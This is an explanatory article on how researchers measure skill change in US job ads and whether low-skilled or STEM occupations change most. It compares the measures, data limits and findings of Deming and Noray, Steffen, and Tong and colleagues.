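# Whether low-skilled jobs face the greatest skill change, and how the answer depends on the definition of skill level

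## What counts as a low-skilled job, and what counts as skill change

New technology changes what people do in their jobs as well as how many jobs there are. An accountant who once kept paper ledgers learns a spreadsheet program, and later a database language, without changing occupation. Researchers often study this process through job ads, because employers list the skills they want and a computer can compare millions of ads from different years. In this literature, skill change is the difference between the skills employers ask for in an occupation's ads in one year and in a later year.

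Researchers disagree about which occupations have the largest skill change. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, found the fastest change in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) occupations. Tong, Wu and Evans (2025), in *Lower-skilled occupations face greater upskilling pressure in U.S. job ads*, found the most change in low-skilled occupations. Both teams used the same commercial database of US job ads, over periods that largely overlap. The answer depends on how researchers rank occupations by skill level, and even more on how they measure change.

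Both teams compare occupations rather than individual workers. An occupation is a group of similar jobs with one code in the Standard Occupational Classification, the system that US statistical agencies use. Computer programmers have one code, and food batchmakers, who make food in large quantities for packaging, have another. The 2010 version has 840 detailed occupations, which are grouped into 461 broad occupations and then into 23 major groups, according to *Occupational Change* (Steffen 2020), an MIT master's thesis that also draws on job ads. These studies exclude occupations that employers seldom advertise. Tong and colleagues, for example, kept the 721 with at least 100 ads every year.

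### Three yardsticks of skill level

Skill count is the number of skills that employers commonly ask for in an occupation's ads. Tong and colleagues call it skill complexity. They list all the skills in an occupation's ads in a given year and count the 5% that appear most often, which are the occupation's core skills. An occupation whose ads name 1,000 different skills has 50 core skills, and one whose ads name 200 has 10.

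This measure requires only the ads, but it captures the breadth of skills and not their depth, and it depends on how finely the list of possible skills is divided. In the database that both teams used, truck driving is a single skill. So is JavaScript, which is only one of the programming languages an employer may list in the same ad. Years of practice can therefore add one skill to a driver's count but five or six to a programmer's. An occupation with many ads may also have a longer list simply because more employers have contributed to it.

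Economists more often measure skill level by pay. Government surveys record pay for nearly every occupation, and employers should pay more for skills that are scarce and useful. But they also pay more for dangerous work, under union contracts, and in industries with high profits. Steffen estimated how much employers pay for particular skills and found that utilities, mining, management and IT still offered much higher pay than food and retail after accounting for the skills employers requested.

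Required education is the schooling an employer asks for at entry. It is easy to understand and compare, but it leaves out what people learn at work, and Steffen argues that the rise in college attendance has made an extra year of schooling a poor proxy for skill. Requirements also shift with the economy. Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared US metropolitan areas hit hard by the 2007–09 recession with areas hit less. Job ads in the hard-hit areas became about 5 percentage points more likely to contain education and experience requirements, and most of the increase remained in 2015. Employers who had raised requirements only because applicants were plentiful would probably have lowered them by then, so Hershbein and Kahn's interpretation, that firms had reorganized around new technology, is plausible. Whatever the cause, an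 occupation's rank by education depends partly on the year a researcher measures it.

Different measures of skill can place the same occupation at very different levels. In the United States, an elevator installer usually starts with a high school diploma and an apprenticeship, and earns about as much as a typical engineer. A mental health counselor usually needs a master's degree and earns little more than half as much. The installer therefore ranks as more skilled than the counselor by pay but less skilled by education. The job zones in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, are one attempt at a compromise. According to O*NET OnLine's *Job Zones*, they group occupations by education, related experience and on-the-job training taken together, so the installer's apprenticeship counts toward the occupation's zone.

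### Wage percentile as a stand-in for skill

Many economists go further and treat an occupation's wage rank as its skill rank. The usual reference is a 2013 article by David Autor and David Dorn on the growth of low-skill service jobs in the United States. Autor and Dorn ranked occupations by their average wage in 1980 and divided them into 100 groups with equal shares of that year's employment. They called an occupation's position in this ranking its skill percentile and plotted later employment growth against it. The share of jobs had grown at the top and bottom of the ranking and shrunk in the middle, a pattern economists call job polarization. They fixed the ranking at 1980 wages so that the trends they were studying could not move an occupation up or down the scale.

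Using wages to measure skill assumes that employers pay mainly for skill. This is a reasonable approximation across hundreds of occupations, since lawyers earn more than dishwashers. It is weaker for any single occupation, as the elevator installer's case suggests, and it can lead writers to describe a finding about badly paid jobs as one about jobs that take little skill. Deming (2015), in a paper on social skills, instead ranked occupations by their percentile in the 1980 education distribution. Steffen ranks by wage but mostly writes of low-, medium- and high-wage occupations, which is the safer label.

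### Skill change, displacement, AI exposure and retraining cost

Displacement (the loss of jobs) and skill change can each happen without the other, though debates about automation often conflate them. Hershbein and Kahn found both cases in areas that the recession hit hard. Among production workers and machine operators, whose work is routine and manual, layoffs rose sharply and employment stayed low for years, but employers made no particular change to the skills they asked for. In clerical, administrative and sales occupations, where the work is routine but mental, employers raised their skill requirements markedly, and employment did not fall relative to other areas.

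AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, not a measure of change that has happened. Researchers usually take O*NET's descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, judge which ones a technology could affect, and add up the results. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) traces this method to earlier work on which jobs could move offshore. Exposure also differs from actual use of AI, which need not bring job losses. *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) found no reduction in job ads in the industries or firms that had adopted more AI, but it looked at total numbers of ads, so losses in particular occupations remain possible.

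Retraining cost is the time, money and effort that a worker spends on meeting new requirements. It depends on the person as well as the job, and researchers can't measure it directly from job ads. Tong and colleagues use the difference between old and new skills as a guide to it, but acknowledge that their data record what employers demand, not what workers spend on retraining. They also distinguish it from the training needed to enter an occupation with no relevant skills. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, but a trained surgeon may need to learn rather little from one year to the next. Someone can learn a simple factory job in a week and still face a hard adjustment when the employer starts to require computer skills. Re-skilling pressure refers to this later learning, which a worker needs to keep or get a job in the same occupation as its requirements change.

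### Three ways to measure skill change

In a hypothetical example, employers commonly ask programmers for 40 skills and food batchmakers for 5. Some years later, they have replaced 8 of the programmers' skills with 8 new ones and 2 of the batchmakers' skills with 2 new ones.

The simplest method is to count the skills added and dropped. On that measure, programmers changed four times as much, with 8 replacements against 2. The method is transparent and needs no theory of how skills relate to each other, but it tends to rank occupations with long skill lists highest because they have more entries to replace.

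A researcher can instead measure the share of the list that was replaced. By this measure the batchmakers show more change, at 40% against 20%. The share does not favor long lists, but a single replacement in a list of five changes it by 20 percentage points. It also counts every replacement equally, whether the new entry is similar to the old one or entirely new to the worker.

The remaining method weights each replacement by how different the new skill is from the old one. A swap adds little if the programmers mostly exchanged one programming language for another, but a lot if one of the batchmakers' new skills is database administration. Had both their new skills been other ways of preparing food, the batchmakers would still lead on the share of skills replaced but might well fall behind on this measure. The result therefore depends on how the researcher decides that two skills are alike.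 Tong and colleagues infer this from the ads, treating skills as close if employers request them together or alongside the same other skills. It is a further assumption that this kind of closeness makes a skill easier to learn. A clinic may well ask for patient care and billing software in the same ad, though experience with one is not much help with the other.

### How job ads become data

Researchers turned to job ads partly because O*NET, the official alternative, is updated infrequently for each occupation. It relies largely on surveys of workers, with an average of 71 observations per occupation, according to Meisenbacher and colleagues. It was not designed to track an occupation from year to year.

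Both sides of the disagreement use a database of job ads from Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies. The company's programs, known as spiders, copy ads from job boards and company websites. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* puts the number of current and past sources at over 220,000; Deming and Noray, in 2020, reported more than 40,000. Employers post the same ad in many places, so when ads with the same job title, employer and location appear within 60 days of each other, Lightcast keeps one. This step and an earlier check at each source remove up to 80% of the ads collected. Even so, Meisenbacher and colleagues cite a University of Virginia comparison in which 29% of the company's ads were duplicates, compared with 6% in the National Labor Exchange, a not-for-profit database.

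Software next tags each ad with skills from the company's list, which has some 15,000 to 16,000 entries in the versions these researchers used. It looks for set phrases and their variants, so a request for someone able to work as a team counts as teamwork. It uses the surrounding text to interpret ambiguous abbreviations such as AWS, which can mean Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. Every month Lightcast re-tags its whole archive with the latest list, so when it added a skill called Generative AI Agents in January 2025, it could find that skill in old ads too. This matters for studying skill change because a skill would otherwise seem to appear in the year the company added it to the list. Re-tagging also means that two teams who obtained the data at different times have slightly different skill data for the same past ads.

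Software also assigns the occupation codes, and it makes larger errors there. Meisenbacher and colleagues report that independent checks found the occupation, education and experience fields in the Burning Glass data to be less than 80% accurate. Work Shift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs* describes a test of four public tools, none of them Lightcast's, that assign an occupation based on a job title. The tools chose the right detailed code 30% to 49% of the time. When an ad gets the wrong code, its skills are counted under the wrong occupation.

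### Which jobs the ads miss

Not every opening appears online, and most of the missing ones ask for less schooling. Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov (2014), in *Understanding Online Job Ads Data*, estimated that employers posted 60% to 70% of all openings on the internet. The share was 80% to 90% for jobs that required a bachelor's degree or more, 40% to 60% for those that required a high school diploma, and 30% to 40% for those that required some college or an associate's degree. These estimates are rough and old. Tong and colleagues cite a more recent estimate of 85% for jobs overall.

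Job ads still cover occupations unevenly, however. The economist Marissa Hashizume compared 2025 ads from the National Labor Exchange with job changes that workers reported in a government survey. LMI on the Web's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* summarizes her results. Construction and extraction made up 6% of job changes but 2% of ads, while computer and mathematical occupations made up 4% of job changes and 7% of ads. Builders often hire through union halls, subcontractors and personal contacts, while a software company may advertise one remote position in dozens of states.

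Lightcast states that the job openings it captures have averaged 99.1% of those in the official US survey since 2013, but concedes that construction and food preparation may be under-represented. Both can be true because the total can match while some occupations have too many ads and others too few. The match by occupation is the one that matters here, and the OECD working paper *How well do online job postings match national sources* found that Lightcast data for four countries, including the United States, matched official figures considerably better by region than by occupation or industry.

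Thin coverage is a smaller problem for Deming and Noray, who studied college graduates, than for Tong and colleagues, whose main finding concerns the part of the labour market with the sparsest ads. Tong and colleagues report that the number of ads per occupation in their data, and the pay and education listed in them, correlate highly with official statistics. These correlations are reassuring about the mix of occupations, but they don't show whether builders who hire by word of mouth want the same skills as those who advertise online. Online ads also over-represent large firms.

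Hershbein and Kahn found that the tilt towards high-skilled occupations in job ads was fairly stable over the years they examined. A constant bias largely cancels out when a researcher compares two dates, but it cancels less well if different sorts of employer have started to advertise. About 80% of the ads in Deming and Noray's combined sample for 2007 and 2019 come from 2019, partly because online advertising had grown so much. Deming and Noray therefore compared ads from the same employer for the same occupation in the same city.

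Even a complete set of job ads would show only what employers ask of new hires. Personnel departments write ads to attract applicants, and some firms advertise when they have no job to fill. Others hire without advertising. Work Shift cites research in which more than 40% of hires took place at establishments that had reported no vacancies at the end of the previous month. Tong and colleagues accept that their data capture changes in hiring expectations, not the present content of jobs. A bookkeeper who has spent twenty years in the same office may lack a skill that the employer now lists in ads for the job, or may have learned it long before the ads mentioned it.

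## Counting skills gained and lost, 2007 to 2019: technology jobs change most

Deming and Noray wanted to explain why some college graduates earn far more than others at first and then lose part of that advantage. They suspected that employers in certain fields keep replacing the skills graduates learned at college, so they measured how quickly each occupation changes. They used the Burning Glass ads from 2007 and 2019 that named an employer. These 22.7 million ads mentioned 15,003 different skills. More than 93% of the ads listed at least one skill, and the average ad listed nine. Because the comparison uses only the first and last years, it misses any skill that came into demand around 2010 and vanished before 2019.

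### New skills and obsolete skills

Deming and Noray began by counting the skills that had appeared or disappeared. They called a skill new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and did not exist in 2007 or had become 20 times more frequent. They called a skill old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and by 2019 had disappeared or become one-fifth as frequent. They describe these thresholds as arbitrary but report that other choices made little difference.

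They compared ads from the same employer for the same occupation in the same city, and adjusted for the education and experience each ad required and the number of skills it listed. The last adjustment matters because a longer ad has more chances to include a new skill. About 29% of ads in 2019 listed at least one new skill. The share was 47% in computer and mathematical occupations and under 20% in education, law, and community and social services. Occupations that gained new skills quickly also lost old ones quickly. About 16% of computer and mathematical ads in 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, while education and healthcare had the lowest rates of obsolescence.

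Requirements for particular software account for about a third of this turnover. The fastest-growing included the programming languages Python and R, Apache Hadoop (a system for processing very large datasets) and Revit (a building design program). Obsolete software included Adobe Flash, which once ran much of the animation on the web, and the page-layout program QuarkXPress. Other changes had more to do with how people work. Business and management ads increasingly listed digital marketing and social media, and healthcare ads increasingly listed electronic medical records, while print advertising and analog design became less common. The share of STEM ads that listed machine learning or artificial intelligence rose from 3.9% in 2007 to 20.4% in 2019.

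A skill counts as new here only if it is new, or nearly new, to job ads as a whole. If food manufacturers started to ask batchmakers for database administration, which other employers already wanted in 2007, the count would not rise. The count therefore captures the arrival of new technology better than the spread of established technology into occupations that had not used it. New technology probably reaches low-skilled jobs largely through that kind of spread, so the count may miss much of the change in them.

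### Adding up the change in every skill

Deming and Noray's main measure does not have this problem, because it tracks every skill within each occupation, whether or not other occupations already used it. For each skill, they calculated the share of the occupation's ads that requested it in 2007 and the share that requested it in 2019. A skill that was absent in one of the years has a share of zero for that year. They then took the difference between the two shares, ignored whether it was a rise or a fall, and added up the differences for all skills:

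Skill change = sum over all skills of | share of ads in 2019 − share of ads in 2007 |

The vertical bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise. In Deming and Noray's example, if 20% of ads for computer scientists listed Python in 2007 and 80% did in 2019, Python adds 0.6 to the occupation's total. A skill that fell from 80% to 20% would also add 0.6. If every ad in an occupation dropped one skill and added another, the total would be 2.

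Deming and Noray also adjusted for changes in the ads themselves, because longer ads would have raised the shares of most skills even if the jobs had stayed the same. They multiplied each occupation's total by the ratio of the total skills listed in 2007 to the total listed in 2019. This lowers the score more for occupations whose skill listings grew more.

The average score, weighted by the number of ads, is 3.01. Computer occupations as a group score highest, at 4.80, followed by advertising, marketing and sales managers at 4.04. Engineers score 3.77. Motor vehicle operators score lowest of any group, at 1.27, and cooks and food preparation workers score 1.38. *Online Appendix for "Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers"* (Deming 2020) lists scores for several hundred detailed occupations with at least 10,000 ads. The table shows some of them.

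| Occupation | Skill change, 2007–2019 |
|---|---|
| Web developers | 6.29 |
| Database administrators | 5.42 |
| Telecommunications equipment installers | 4.94 |
| Computer programmers | 4.44 |
| Accountants and auditors | 3.72 |
| Production workers' helpers | 3.64 |
| Construction laborers | 2.93 |
| Lawyers | 2.54 |
| Registered nurses | 2.40 |
| Surgeons | 1.52 |
| Hand packers | 1.50 |
| Elementary school teachers | 1.43 |
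| Restaurant cooks | 1.24 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 1.12 |
| Bus drivers | 1.03 |

Most of the occupations at the top of the ranking employ graduates, and many of those at the bottom are low-paid service or driving jobs. But the ranking follows technology more closely than skill level. Surgeons and hand packers have almost the same score, despite very different pay and education. Construction laborers score higher than lawyers and nurses, and telecommunications installers, who rarely need a degree, score higher than programmers. Deming and Noray make their claim about STEM and other technology-intensive occupations, and do not claim that skill change rises steadily with skill level.

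### What the sum leaves out and what it exaggerates

Deming and Noray point out that nearly all the professional jobs with low scores are in education and healthcare, where many workers need a license or certificate. If medical schools change what they teach, hospitals don't need to list the new skills in their ads, since employers know that recently trained doctors have them. The measure may then understate how much the job has changed, so the surgeons' score is weak evidence that surgery has changed little. The same caution applies to some jobs that require much less schooling, since hairdressers and truck drivers also need licenses in the United States. Deming and Noray's main earnings results hold when they leave out education and healthcare.

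A change of wording can have the opposite effect, making a job seem to change when it hasn't. An employer who used to ask for teamwork may now ask for collaboration and mean the same thing. Deming and Noray grouped many of the skills into broader categories, such as social skills, customer service and data analysis, partly to avoid mistaking such a shift for a change in the job. But the formula adds up changes in individual skills, so a switch between two entries in the company's list can still raise an occupation's score.

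A larger problem in comparing low-skilled with high-skilled jobs is that the sum, like a simple count of replacements, tends to be bigger where ads list more skills. If employers replace a quarter of the listed skills in two occupations, the one whose ads list 12 skills scores 6 and the one whose ads list 4 scores 2. The rescaling does not correct this, because it compares an occupation's 2007 ads only with its own 2019 ads. If the lists in both occupations stayed the same length, it would leave both totals unchanged.

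An occupation's score also has a ceiling, which depends on how many skills its ads list. For any one year, the shares for all skills in an occupation add up to the average number of skills per ad. Before the rescaling, an occupation whose ads list 4 skills therefore cannot score more than 8, even if employers replace all of them. An occupation whose ads list 12 would reach 8 if employers replaced only a third of them. This must account for some of the gap between web developers and bus drivers, though the published scores do not show how much.

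The sum is a reasonable measure of the number of changes, since a worker who has to learn three new things may well face more work than one who has to learn one. But it is a poor guide to how much of a job has changed, and it doesn't account for how hard each new skill is to learn. Tong and colleagues criticize it for both reasons, and in their data the ranking reverses once they allow for the distance between old and new skills.

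### Learning against obsolescence

Deming and Noray use the scores to explain how earnings grow over a career. In their model, a worker starts a career with skills learned at college and gets better at the job every year. Meanwhile, some of the job's tasks disappear and new ones replace them. Experience makes a worker more productive at familiar tasks, but the worker has to learn each new task from scratch. Earnings depend on which process is faster. In year t of a career they are:

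Earnings = w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

In the formula, w is the wage the career pays for each unit of skill, H is the skill the worker brings from college, and a is how much the worker learns each year, which depends on ability. Δ (delta) is the share of the career's tasks that are new each year. The middle part grows with experience, and the last part shrinks as old tasks disappear.

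Suppose two graduates each start with 10 units of skill and learn 1 unit a year. The first enters a career where 2% of tasks change each year. The second enters one where 3% change, and it pays 30% more at the start. Ten years later, the first graduate's earnings have risen by 63% and the second's by 47%, so the second's pay advantage has shrunk from 30% to 17%.

The model also predicts that some workers, especially fast learners, will leave fast-changing careers. Fast learners do better in any career, but much of their advantage comes from skills that build up over the years, and those skills keep losing value in a fast-changing career. A fast learner may therefore take a high starting wage in a technology job and later move to a field where experience keeps its value longer. When two careers draw equally on what the worker learned at college, the model predicts a move only if the faster-changing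 career also paid more at the start, because otherwise the worker would never have chosen it.

Deming and Noray use the skill change score to stand in for Δ, although Δ is a share of tasks and the score is a sum that can be well above 1. The substitution works if occupations with higher scores also lose a larger share of their tasks, which is less certain when some ads list many more skills than others. The assumption that workers learn every new task from scratch is also strong. Deming and Noray cite research by John Horton and Prasanna Tambe on the period after Apple said it would not support Flash. Demand for Flash collapsed, but programmers' wages did not suffer, because they quickly picked up other technical skills. Programmers who can do that lose much less from each replaced task than workers in the model do.

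Experienced technology workers seem to face new skill requirements as often as beginners do. In 2019, around 41% of ads for computer, mathematical, engineering and architecture jobs asked for a new skill, meaning one that employers hardly mentioned in 2007, whether the job was for beginners or for people with 12 or more years of experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for entry-level jobs to 24% for jobs that required at least four years of experience.

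### What graduates earn as they get older

Deming and Noray tested the model with 2009 to 2017 data from the American Community Survey, a large government survey that records people's earnings, occupations and college majors. They gave each major a score, the average skill change in the occupations its graduates held between the ages of 23 and 26. Computer science scored 4.06, engineering 3.52 and business 3.30, while education had the lowest score, 1.84. The work of life scientists changes quickly, but few biology graduates become scientists, so biology scored 2.76, below the average for all job ads. Deming and Noray then compared the earnings of graduates of the same age with different majors, adjusting for characteristics such as sex, race and graduate education.

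The earnings advantage of a fast-changing major shrinks with age. A major whose score is one standard deviation higher pays 30% more at age 24 and 20% more at age 50. One standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary, is about the gap between computer science or engineering and a more general major such as biology, history or English. Without education majors, the decline is much steeper, from 52% to 16%. Education majors make up only 9% of the sample, but nearly two-thirds of them become teachers. Teachers' job ads change little, and their fixed pay scales would hide any obsolescence of their skills. Deming and Noray's plain-language summary gives figures of about 50% at age 24 and 16% at age 50, which are closer to the results without education majors than to the main result.

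Individual majors show the same pattern. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than graduates in most other fields early in their careers and 33% more by age 50. The article's percentages are differences in log earnings, which understate large gaps, and the summary gives the converted figures of 57% and 39%. Business graduates' advantage fell from 38% to 20%. According to Deming's appendix, computer science and engineering graduates earned an average of about $48,700 a year at age 24, in 2016 dollars, compared with $34,400 for social science graduates. At age 40, the averages were $105,700 and $99,600. By age 50, graduates in the life and physical sciences earned slightly more than either group, partly because so many of them had gone to graduate school.

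The decline seems to come from the jobs rather than the degrees. People with other majors who worked in STEM jobs earned nearly 40% more at first, but 20% more within a decade. Computer science and engineering graduates who worked outside STEM had an earnings advantage that grew with age. This fits the idea that STEM job requirements keep changing, and is hard to reconcile with the view that STEM degrees simply attract people who peak early. An earlier draft, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray 2018), stated the result more strongly, putting the fall in the return to applied STEM degrees at more than half within ten years.

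Graduates also leave computer and engineering occupations, as the model predicts. At age 26, 59% of computer science and engineering graduates worked in these occupations. By age 50 the share was 41%, and management jobs outside STEM accounted for almost all of the difference. Promotion could also explain these figures, since an engineer who becomes a general manager may be moving up rather than escaping obsolete skills. Deming and Noray acknowledge that their model leaves out career ladders and differences in training.

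The evidence on ability comes from two long-running surveys of young Americans that include scores on the Armed Forces Qualifying Test, an aptitude test. At age 23, the share of graduates with STEM jobs was 4.9 percentage points higher among those who scored one standard deviation above average than among average scorers. By age 34, the gap had shrunk to 1.6 points. Deming and Noray write that it disappears by age 40, but their survey sample stops at 34, so that claim is an extrapolation.

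Graduates in general subjects are more likely to be studying or working part-time in their twenties, which could distort comparisons at the youngest ages. Deming and Noray estimated what these people would have earned under a range of assumptions. The decline for computer science and engineering majors remained even when they assumed very high earnings for the missing graduates of other majors, but the decline for business majors was more sensitive to the assumptions. Pay can also remain high while the earnings advantage shrinks. Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce's *Workers with a Four-Year Degree Earn $81,000 at the Median* (2025) gives median earnings of $98,000 for STEM graduates aged 25 to 54, compared with $58,000 for those in education and public service.

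All of this evidence concerns people with four-year degrees. Among them, a higher skill change score goes with a high starting salary and slower salary growth afterwards, which is some reason to think the score captures something real about graduate jobs. This evidence cannot show whether programmers face more obsolescence than truck drivers or food batchmakers, most of whom are not in the sample. A truck driver's low score might mean that the job has hardly changed or that trucking companies write short ads, and Deming and Noray have no earnings data that could distinguish between the two.

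### Skill change before 2007

The pace of skill change in STEM jobs has varied over time. Deming and Noray used newspaper ads that Enghin Atalay and colleagues had collected from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe* to calculate skill change over successive five-year periods from 1973 to 1998. The rate in STEM occupations more than doubled between the mid-1970s and about 1980, when personal computers were starting to reach offices. It rose again in the mid-1980s and fell in the 1990s. In other occupations it stayed roughly constant.

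The pay of young STEM workers followed a similar path. In 1974–78, those aged 23 to 26 had almost no extra pay premium over older STEM workers. The premium rose to 18% and then 24% over the next ten years, then fell to 8% by 1994–98. Neither older STEM workers nor young workers in other fields had comparable swings. This supports the view that employers pay more for recent training when job requirements change quickly.

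The newspaper ads and the online data use different lists of skills, so their levels are not comparable, but STEM can be compared with other occupations within each period. STEM occupations changed faster in the 1980s and between 2007 and 2019, but not in the late 1970s or the 1990s.

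## Ranking jobs by pay, 2010 to 2018, and testing automation as the cause

In the MIT thesis, Steffen used job ads from the same company as Deming and Noray but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Steffen ranked occupations by their 2010 pay and found that low- and medium-wage occupations changed more over the next eight years than high-wage ones. Steffen named automation as the most likely cause. The finding about pay depends on Steffen's measure of change, which treats long lists of skills, and lists of similar skills, very differently from Deming and Noray's sum.

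### Comparing proportions

Steffen dropped military occupations and those with fewer than 1,000 ads a year, which left 556. Steffen used Burning Glass's 658 skill clusters instead of individual skills because employers tend to fill ads with fashionable terms. For example, an ad that lists both AWS and Azure, the cloud computing services of Amazon and Microsoft, counts as naming one cluster, Cloud Solutions.

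For each occupation and year, Steffen calculated the share of all skill requests that fell in each cluster. The 658 shares add up to 1. Together they define an arrow in a space with 658 dimensions, and the angle between the 2010 arrow and the 2018 arrow shows how much the mix of requests has changed. The usual way to express this angle is cosine similarity:

Similarity = sum over all clusters of (2010 share × 2018 share) ÷ (L2010 × L2018)

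L is the length of each year's arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared shares. Similarity is 1 if the proportions are the same in both years and 0 if the two years have no cluster in common. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so a larger distance means more change.

Suppose every ad for machine operators lists the same 4 skills and every ad for engineers lists the same 10, with each skill in a list from a different cluster. Employers replace one of the operators' skills and two of the engineers' with skills from new clusters. The operators' distance is 0.25 and the engineers' is 0.20, because in this simple case the distance equals the share of the list that employers replaced. Deming and Noray's sum would be 2 for the operators and 4 for the engineers. If one of the engineers' new skills came from the same cluster as the skill it replaced, their distance would fall to 0.10,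 but the sum would still be 4.

Both of Steffen's choices therefore lower the scores of technology jobs. Using shares removes the advantage of long skill lists, and clustering removes swaps between similar products, which are most common in software. But clustering treats replacing one scripting language with another as no change, while replacing it with a cloud service counts as much as replacing it with food preparation. The measure also gives most weight to the clusters that employers request most, so a new requirement that makes up 1% of requests hardly affects the result, however hard it is to learn.

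### Why lumberjacks changed so much

The skills requested in lumberjack ads in 2010 and 2018 have a similarity of 0.37, one of the largest changes in Steffen's data. The ads asked for landscaping and, increasingly, for agronomy and farming. Steffen did not expect this and does not claim to know the reason. Burning Glass's re-tagging of old ads rules out inconsistent tagging as the cause, but Steffen accepts that employers may have replaced one word with a synonym.

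The new requests include agronomy, the science of growing crops, which has little to do with felling trees. The 2018 ads may therefore have come from different kinds of employer, or the software may have given some farming and landscaping ads the lumberjack code. Logging companies that hire by word of mouth post few ads that could outweigh such cases. A small occupation's score can therefore change a lot even if the work stays the same. The 30 most relevant clusters also account for about 66% of requests for lumberjacks, compared with 12% for data scientists, which makes the lumberjack angle more sensitive to a few large shifts.

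### Pay in the plot and in the regression

Steffen plots each occupation's skill-change score against its 2010 wage percentile and finds that lower-paid jobs changed more. A second plot, which treats each combination of occupation and industry separately, shows a similar trend. Steffen concludes that workers in low- and medium-wage jobs earn less and have to re-skill more to keep their jobs.

Steffen then ran a regression, which estimates how much each factor matters when the others stay the same. The three factors were an occupation's pay, the total wages employers pay across the occupation, and a score for how suitable its tasks are for machine learning. One version divided occupations into three pay groups. The table shows its results with and without controls for the kinds of skill each occupation requires. Asterisks mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

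| Estimated effect on skill change | Without skill controls | With skill controls |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-wage compared with low-wage | +0.02* | +0.01 |
| High-wage compared with low-wage | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| One more point of suitability for machine learning | +0.06* | +0.08* |
| Share of variation explained | 10% | 20% |

Pay made little difference to how much an occupation's skills changed. Medium-wage occupations changed slightly more than low-wage ones in one of two regressions, and high-wage occupations did not differ significantly from low-wage ones in either. Two further regressions used pay and its square instead of pay groups, and neither term was significant. That is weak evidence on its own, because pay and its square are closely correlated and a regression can't easily separate their effects. The comparison of pay groups does not have this problem.

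The plot and the regression could both be right. If low-paid occupations tend to have higher suitability scores, the regression would attribute to suitability a difference in skill change that the plot shows between pay levels. Steffen could have checked this with a regression on pay alone, but every version includes suitability. The evidence that low-paid jobs changed more than high-paid ones therefore comes from the plot, and Steffen gives no averages for the pay groups.

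The direction of these effects needs checking because the thesis has a labelling error. Steffen calls the measure "cosine distance" but gives the formula for cosine similarity, where 1 means no change. If the regression had used similarity, a positive effect would mean that suitable occupations changed less. A later draft, *Occupational Skill Compositions and the Values of Skills*, corrects the formula but keeps the same regression table, where the outcome is called skill change.

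The estimates are too small to be similarities, so the regression must have used distance, which means that occupations more suitable for machine learning changed more. In the version without skill controls, the predicted score for a low-wage occupation is −0.10 plus 0.06 for each point of suitability, less a small amount for total wages. Suitability runs from 1 to 5, so the prediction can't be higher than about 0.2. If these scores were similarities, nearly every occupation would have changed more than lumberjacks, whose score of 0.37 Steffen describes as one of the larger changes.

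Steffen has not published the study in a journal. Steffen's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists the later draft as a working paper from July 2021, and that draft still has a "TODO" where the number of occupations should be. The abstract of Steffen's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Information Technology, Human Capital, and the Future of Work*, describes data extended to 2020 but does not mention the pay pattern. Tong and colleagues used a different measure and also found more change in low-paid occupations, which gives the pattern some support.

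### Suitability for machine learning as a predictor

Steffen tested which of three theories best explains the changes. Skill-biased technological change raises demand for highly skilled workers. Routine-biased technological change replaces workers in tasks that follow set steps, many of them in middle-paid jobs. Under directed technological change, inventors concentrate on the largest markets, so occupations with the highest total wages should change most. Steffen used pay to test the first theory, suitability for machine learning to test the second, and total wages to test the third.

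Total wages had a significant effect, but occupations with higher totals changed less, the opposite of what the automation explanation predicts. Steffen finds this puzzling and suggests that useful inventions may be harder to find in those occupations. A simpler explanation is that large occupations have ads from many employers, so the mix of skills requested is steadier than in a small occupation such as logging.

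Steffen interprets the pay pattern inconsistently, first as evidence of routine-biased change and later as evidence of skill-biased change. Steffen concludes in favor of routine-biased change because suitability was significant and pay was not, but in the later draft claims only that routine-biased change explains some of the results. The pay pattern alone can't show which theory is right, because both mainly predict which workers employers will want, not whose job ads will change most.

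Erik Brynjolfsson (who supervised the thesis), Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock created the suitability scores by asking people to rate how well machine learning could perform the work activities in O*NET, then combining the ratings for each occupation. Steffen uses the scores to measure how routine an occupation is and prefers them to an older measure, which relies on data that nobody maintains any more. But a task is routine if a programmer can write down its steps, and machine learning is most useful for tasks where nobody can, such as recognizing faces. An occupation can therefore score high without being routine.

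Ads changed more in occupations whose tasks looked suitable for machine learning, but this correlation does not show that employers had adopted machine learning, and few had done so in the early 2010s. It also can't show whether the jobs came to require more or less skill, because cosine distance measures only the amount of change. Other features of an occupation could explain both its suitability score and the change in its ads. For example, clerical jobs involve a lot of structured data, which makes them suitable for machine learning, and employers could have introduced new office software in the same jobs for unrelated reasons.

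Steffen mentions patent-based scores for exposure to AI, software and robots, but the reported regressions use only suitability for machine learning. The software and robot scores would have been a more direct test of automation in this period, because employers were already using both technologies widely by 2010. The skills listed in job ads give some evidence on software. Occupations whose ads asked for information technology or engineering skills changed more, as did those whose ads asked for maintenance and repair. The result for information technology and engineering agrees with Deming and Noray, even though Steffen's measure removes the advantage of long skill lists.

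### Recessions and investment in computers

A better test of automation would observe firms' investment in technology as well as their job ads. Hershbein and Kahn did this when they compared areas hit hard and less hard by the 2007–09 recession, using nearly 100 million ads from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. They theorize that firms put off reorganizing while business is good, because it disrupts production, and do it in a recession, when there is less production to lose.

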